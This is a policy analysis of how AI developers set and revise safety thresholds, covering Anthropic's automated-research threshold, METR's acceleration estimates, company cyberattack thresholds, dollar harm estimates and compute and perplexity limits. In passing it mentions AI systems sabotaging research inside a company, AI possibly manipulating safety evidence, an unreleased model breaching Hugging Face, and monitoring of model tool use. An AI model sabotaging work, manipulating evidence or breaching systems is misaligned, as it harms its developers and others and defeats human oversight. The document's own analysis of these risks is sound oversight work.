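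METR also spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the results of other ways of analyzing the data. Converted to the policy's example, they look like this:

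| | Acceleration | Gain in a year, if a normal year brings ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1.1 | 11 times |
| Estimate including other companies' models | 1.4 | 22 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 65 times |
| **Threshold** | **2.0** | **81 times** |
| Highest estimate | 2.9 | 585 times |

The conversion is only illustrative, since METR measured progress by benchmark results and not by effective compute. But it shows that, depending on the analysis, the same data could support a finding that progress had barely accelerated or that it was far past the threshold.

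The cause was uncertain too. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. According to Lorica, most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Other researchers can't easily check these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster.

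### November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it worked out whether it had crossed the threshold, and several of its statements about this appeared in its prospectus. Zinner compares successive versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

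Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on November 9. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." It thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff.

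METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. But METR found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results evaluators can verify.

The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

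The system card is about one model and the prospectus is about a trend, so they don't contradict each other. But together they show a weakness in assessing this threshold one model at a time. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's contribution to speeding up research was "in line with current trends." If the trend is already close to double the old rate, keeping up with it is not reassuring, because each new model could pass this check while the overall pace crossed the threshold.

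Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the finding about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. More generally, he argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each model and then decides by feel whether it has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of these decisions are good.

Relying on expectations makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But it also means outsiders can't evaluate the determination. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the material Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment.

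The setting may also have affected the decision. Investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, a reason for disclosure that doesn't apply to a blog post. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offers about 801 million of the company's own shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

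### What crossing the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. Under the July policy, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security problems and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems
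- assess its models systematically for dangerous goals
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one independent external review

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6 the company reached its goal of outperforming its paid outsiders, at least for its biological weapons safeguards.

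Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it on its own. Under this standard, a developer at the threshold should present a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state's hackers try to steal them or the developer's own chief executive tries to misuse them. The developer should also consider whether an AI system has manipulated the evidence, because AI may have done much of the safety research by then.

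Anthropic does make promises that depend on competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. It also defines a highly capable model as one that crosses this threshold, so when a determination is based on expected models, it is unclear which of these promises already apply.

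Anthropic then slowed down in one respect. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's actions as voluntary first steps toward legislation, which would include limits on the speed of AI progress. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

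The pause went beyond what the policy required, but its effect on this risk is limited. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, it said the danger at AI R&D-4 came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company. Holding back a public release doesn't prevent such sabotage while employees still use the model for research. It could help indirectly by giving safety staff more time or leaving competitors with less to catch up to.

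### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which participants can't achieve alone what they could together. The total risk depends on what every leading developer does. If one company paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

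A pause by Anthropic could reduce risk even if other companies continued. Suppose Anthropic's models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful competitor's had a 3% chance. If Anthropic stopped, the total risk would fall from about 4% to 3%. Stopping would make the world more dangerous only if it raised the competitor's risk above 4%, perhaps because the competitor gained Anthropic's researchers and customers, or no longer felt pressure to copy its safety practices. The argument against pausing therefore depends on how much Anthropic's presence improves other companies' behavior.

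Amodei believes Anthropic makes its competitors much more careful. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field." If Anthropic makes competitors both more careful and faster, the net effect could be good or bad.

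A company with so much to gain may not judge this fairly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow AI development unless the whole industry does.

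A promise to pause is most valuable to the public when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it reached that point. But a promise that a company would break under pressure gives false reassurance, and people may be better off knowing in advance that the company won't pause unilaterally.

### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

Timing alone doesn't reliably show why a company changed a rule, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. It also helps to ask whether the reason for the change would be just as good if the latest model were far from the threshold, and whether the company reported the result under both the old and new wording. When Goos and colleagues loosened their criteria for good reporting, they published the results under both the old and new criteria.

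Here is how these questions apply to the threshold for automated research:

| Change | Did crossing become harder? | Were models close to the old threshold? | Would the reason hold for a much weaker model? | Did Anthropic report the result under the old wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, threshold added | No, it was new | No sign of it | Yes | There was none |
| March 2025, split into two levels | No | No sign of it | Yes | Not needed |
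| February 2026, entry-level test dropped | Yes | Yes | Only partly | For Opus 4.6 only |
| April 2026, doubling clarified | Yes, on one reading | Possibly | Yes | No |
| July 2026, comparison with past progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two changes are easy to defend. Adding a threshold gave Anthropic more to comply with, and splitting it let the company match safeguards to different levels of ability. When Anthropic made the first change, it also relaxed its policy by turning the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint, although its stated reason was about how dangerous the ability is, not about a test result.

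The 2025 wording already referred to the rate of effective scaling, which is about progress and not productivity. This is good evidence that Anthropic's April change clarified what it had meant all along. The change can still look suspicious because Anthropic chose the reading that was harder to meet, and it may already have met the easier one. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of productivity, but a critic could have used it to argue that productivity had at least doubled. Anthropic also described the change inconsistently, writing on its website that the substance was not significantly different but mentioning "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

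The February change does worst because Anthropic removed the entry-level test two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to show that its models hadn't passed it. The collective action argument explains why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone, but not why a model that could do a junior researcher's job should no longer count as crossing the threshold. A better explanation is that the test had become too subjective to be useful. That is a real problem, but it arose only because the models were close to passing. Anthropic had at least reported a result for Opus 4.6, and the new policy still addresses the underlying concern through a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt about the change by continuing to report whether newer models passed the old test.

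Ending the commitment to pause also loosened the rules as Anthropic was becoming less able to show that its models were below its thresholds. Its reason for ending the commitment doesn't depend on any test result. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, so it needs to explain what changed. The company argues that a race in which others refuse to pause has become more likely, which is a forecast that critics can dispute.

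The July revision is the hardest to judge. If the threshold exists to detect self-reinforcing acceleration, steady progress shouldn't trigger it, however much AI contributes. Yet AI that does most of the research could leave people unable to follow what is happening even if the pace stays the same, and Anthropic warned investors in November about losing visibility into its own processes. The revision took effect on July 8, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold as of July 15. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after the revision, which counts against the view that it was trying to avoid that outcome. The August risk report would have been a good place to say whether the models had crossed the threshold under the April wording.

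## Three companies' thresholds for cyberattack capability

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped cyberattacks from the dangers the policy covers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have cyber thresholds, but OpenAI's describe what an AI model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm the model would add. A model can therefore meet one company's threshold without meeting the other's.

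### Ability and added harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collected the companies' wording, which amounts to this:

| Company and level | What counts as crossing | What the threshold describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Ability |
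| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale," compared with a world without generative AI | Added harm |
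| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold | None |

OpenAI set out its two levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and still used the same definition of Critical in September 2026. Anthropic never had a cyber threshold. In its 2025 policy, it wrote that AI able to greatly enhance destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards weren't clear yet. It removed this passage when it rewrote the policy, without settling on either, and Anterola and colleagues still found no cyber threshold in July.

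An AI model that can carry out an entire ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, has the ability OpenAI describes at the High level. How much harm the model adds depends on circumstances outside it, such as how many more attacks criminals would attempt and how good their existing tools are. If criminals only swapped one tool for another, the model would add little harm and wouldn't meet Google's definition.

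A model could also add severe harm without clearly meeting OpenAI's definition of High. For example, it might automate nothing but give skilled attackers advice that makes their attacks on power grids succeed more often.

### Two models in April 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. Anterola and colleagues compiled results from AISI and OpenAI:

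| AI model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and launched the Trusted Access program. Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the network and also found a previously unknown flaw in real software. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so required nothing.

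Outsiders had no published rule to check Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview against. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, since a company can add safeguards that its policy doesn't require.

The test results are also imprecise because each model had only ten attempts. If the two models were equally good, a gap as large as the one between two and six completions would still arise by chance about 17% of the time. In an earlier AISI report, Mythos Preview completed only three of ten attempts.

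### How OpenAI classified Astra as Critical

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical, the level above High. It had not rated any earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

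Experts then gave Astra harder targets. It took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and it combined several operating system flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

These examples are impressive, but they involve a browser and an operating system. The definition requires "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many would be enough. It resolved the doubt cautiously, as it had with ChatGPT agent's biological capability in 2025. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited the word "many" to argue that it needed more evidence.

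OpenAI was responding both to the classification and to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another of its unreleased models, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The company also began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools. It estimated that monitoring on this scale takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

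OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the classification. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stronger protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

Later evidence supports the distinction between Sol and Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers did not deliberately plant any way in. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 tests before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, and Sol failed every one. The two levels therefore seem to separate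 models with very different abilities, though this doesn't show that either level is set in the right place.

### Starting from a tolerable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes justifying a capability threshold by starting with a risk threshold. In American aviation, for example, the limit for failures that prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

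An AI company might, for example, decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. It would map out how people could use AI to cause such an attack, then estimate which abilities would raise the chance by that much. Those abilities would become the capability threshold. The same analysis should indicate which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

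This procedure would supply both arguments that Michael Kane wanted for a passing score on an exam. The risk threshold sets the appropriate level of risk and can be defended on its own, and the risk estimate connects that threshold to something evaluators can test. The procedure would also make it harder for a company to decide how much risk is acceptable after seeing what its newest model can do.

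Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They also warn that a strict risk limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They think risk thresholds should inform where a company sets its capability thresholds but not determine it.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which means weighing harms against benefits and judging how much the cost of safeguards should count. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for this role. A company that sets its own limit chooses how much risk other people must bear for a product it profits from.

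### An estimate in dollars

Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate the harm a model like Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. For each kind of attack:

Added harm = (attempts × success probability × harm per success, with AI) − (attempts × success probability × harm per success, without AI)

For example, they assume that without AI, large companies would face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year, with a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that AI leads to 10% more attempts and that 60% of these 5,000 extra attempts succeed, which adds 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Existing attackers carry on as before, so their harm cancels out when the baseline is subtracted.

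Here is the full calculation:

| Kind of attack | Attempts without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Low-skill malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
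| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of advanced attack | Varies | 2–5% | Up to 1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

Few of these figures were measured. Other researchers estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided that sum among ten kinds of attack, choosing numbers that would add up to the total. The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts on AISI's simulated network, which is very different from attacking real companies whose staff are trying to stop it. Another method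 in the same paper, multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, gives only 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining AI figures themselves. They describe all these values as illustrative and warn against using them for release decisions.

They compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. They treat this figure only as a rough reference point, because the law applies it to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly sum of mostly small crimes. The figure is also very low for this purpose. It is 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime, so a translation tool that helped scammers enough to increase cybercrime by that much would reach it.

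The calculation doesn't show where a capability threshold should go either. For a model that never completes AISI's network, the total is still about $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. The total is $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's two completions. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to a model much weaker than either of the two released in April.

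### Changing one assumption

The total moves a long way when one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Added harm with public access |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion |
| AI used for defense prevents 75% of the added harm from the first four kinds of attack | $30.7 billion |
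| Existing attackers also get AI's higher success rates in the first six kinds of attack | About $164 billion |

The last row matters because there is no obvious reason why only new attackers would use the model. For ransomware against large companies, for instance, 55,000 attempts at a 60% success rate would cause $132 billion of harm, which is $32 billion above the baseline. In the original calculation, the increase was $12 billion.

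Every total in the table is still far above $1 billion, so if that is the limit, the case against unrestricted public access holds under all these changes. A much higher limit would reverse that conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the totals reaches $200 billion.

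Stelling and colleagues found that Google doesn't define "severe". A model like Mythos Preview would meet OpenAI's High threshold, which is about ability. These estimates would put it below Google's threshold if Google meant what OpenAI means by "severe", but above it if Google meant $1 billion.

The answer is even less stable when a company restricts access. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting customers would leave only 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 0.9% of the harm from groups that attack large companies. Under these assumptions, added harm falls to $0.32 billion, below the limit. If vetting left 5% of the harm from the second group, the total would be about $1.05 billion, and the release would fail. Neither percentage was measured, and a company eager to release its model could easily persuade itself that the lower one was right.

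### How the companies' policies score

The policies contain little that could settle such disputes. Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many of the criteria match practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. A researcher scored each policy from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the results.

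Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, compared with a median of 18%. A policy that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

The companies scored especially low on stating a tolerable level of risk. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16%. No company stated both a severity of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept, and Koessler and colleagues' procedure has to start from both. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds.

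No company scored above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users can trick a model into helping with an attack. In one set of tests using such tricks, OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but without a standard set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% is enough. Astra also has other safeguards, so an attacker may not get an answer even when the model fails to refuse.

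Stelling and colleagues also noted that OpenAI described the security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical ones. OpenAI was still defining stronger requirements for its research systems when it found that Astra might be Critical. A threshold is less useful if the company has to work out its response after a model crosses it.

According to their report, a draft of xAI's policy had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's cyber thresholds. The timing was convenient for xAI, though the company may have had good reasons for the change.

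A company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high, and the scores don't measure whether the company keeps its promises. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Rankings depend on what the evaluators look for. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in these scores, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, written before the company removed the policy's passage on cyberattacks.

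### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold for all companies, which any company could make stricter. Without one, they argue, a company with weak rules puts pressure on its competitors to loosen theirs. The Anthropic and OpenAI policies that Stelling and colleagues examined let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do, which allows for this loosening. California's law doesn't solve the problem, because it penalizes developers for violating their own frameworks, not for falling short of a shared standard.

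Their proposed minimum for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete AISI's 32-step network at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) and a number of attempts chosen in advance. Fixing the budget matters because models get further with more tokens. They chose this point because no model had completed the network before 2026, so completing it marks a visible change in ability. No one has shown that the risk becomes intolerable at that point.

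The rule also has a statistical flaw, because one lucky success can trigger it. Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the rule about 40% of the time in 10 attempts and about 92% of the time in 50. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would take at least three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would meet that requirement, but GPT-5.5 would not.

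This minimum might also come too late. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, two months before GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the network. If OpenAI was right to add safeguards then, a company that followed only the common minimum would have waited too long. Anterola and colleagues propose higher steps for more advanced abilities and would let companies act earlier, but companies under competitive pressure may treat the minimum as all that anyone can reasonably expect of them.

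A common measure is easier to find for automated AI research. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's is double the normal rate for a year. If "several months" means three, both require 12 months of progress beyond the normal amount, because OpenAI's requires 15 months' worth in three months and Anthropic's requires 24 months' worth in 12. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum of five times the normal rate for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.66 times the normal rate, so it didn't qualify. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set a number.

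Another laboratory can repeat the cyber test and get a comparable result, so two companies could at least discover that they disagree. The same paper also contains a much less reliable number. Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective use of a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of what public access allows. That figure is $1 billion divided by $67.9 billion, and they call it an illustration. But a regulator could copy "1.5%" into a rule as easily as psychologists copied .95, and companies would then have to prove they met a standard derived mostly from guesses.

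## Proposed limits on compute and perplexity

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Training compute and perplexity are both much easier to check than a written capability threshold. But like a fit index, each also depends on things other than the one people care about.

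### Where the compute thresholds came from

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so regulators can know in advance which models to examine. The usual approximation is six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. A model ten times as large takes about 10²⁶ on the same text.

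EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. The European Commission explained that this threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later wrote the same number into SB 53. A temporary threshold thus became state law, much as Nunnally's .70 for early research became a general standard.

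*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes the compute and perplexity limits as proxies for capability. Neither limit came from a study showing that danger begins at that value.

Under the EU law, a company whose model is above the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. California's law includes its threshold in the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it doesn't qualify, however capable it is. The state's technology department has to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting in 2027.

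### Why compute has become a worse guide

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithmic gains triple the effect of each operation every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included models that advanced the frontier, and some had used far less compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish said that a rule based only on the 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation.

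Anthropic seems unlikely to be keeping its models just under the 10²⁶ threshold, though a skeptic might suspect this given how published alphas cluster just above .70. Models limited to avoid the threshold should be just below it, not far below. Anthropic has also recommended since June that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

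Cutting the compute limit tenfold would offset only about two years of progress if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. The lower limit would also cover weaker models, although small companies would avoid these false positives if the rule applied only to large developers.

Developers have also changed how they train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to RL and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A count of training operations doesn't include the computing power these steps use each time someone asks a question.

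Counting RL as part of training doesn't solve the problem, because the Claude figures already include it, according to a clarification from McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters, because a smaller one might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A commenter replied that McCandlish said "most," and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

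### How to calculate perplexity

Suppose a model has to predict the words "the dog barked at," one at a time. Before each word, it gives every possible next word a probability. The calculation uses only the probability it gave to the word that actually came next:

| Word | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| the | .50 | 0.69 |
| dog | .10 | 2.30 |
| barked | .25 | 1.39 |
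| at | .80 | 0.22 |
| **Average** | | **1.15** |

For n predictions with probabilities pᵢ:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

The log-perplexity here is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss," or "pretraining loss" when they measure it before RL.

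A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct predictions. Suppose one model gives the right word a probability of .40 four times in a row, but each time gives some wrong word .60. Its first choice is always wrong, and its perplexity is 2.5. Another model gives the right word .90 three times and .01 once. It is right three times out of four, but its perplexity is 3.4 because a very low probability for the right word raises perplexity sharply. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

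### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods merely harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Progress in prediction should therefore show how general ability is advancing, even without tests for the abilities that come next.

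overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68–0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities," still to come |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's data on 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes about five months at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on a limit and build the safeguards to go with it.

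The shape of the curve is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post that collects reactions, notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration could be an artifact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The lack of such predictions matters more for a limit than for a research tool. OpenAI can say that 0.76 went with a leap in mathematics only because it has already trained such a model, and it can't yet say what a model at 0.69 will be able to do.

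Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes their two principles. The first is that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit.

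Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ." They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also don't explain how a perplexity score would measure a gap between AI and people.

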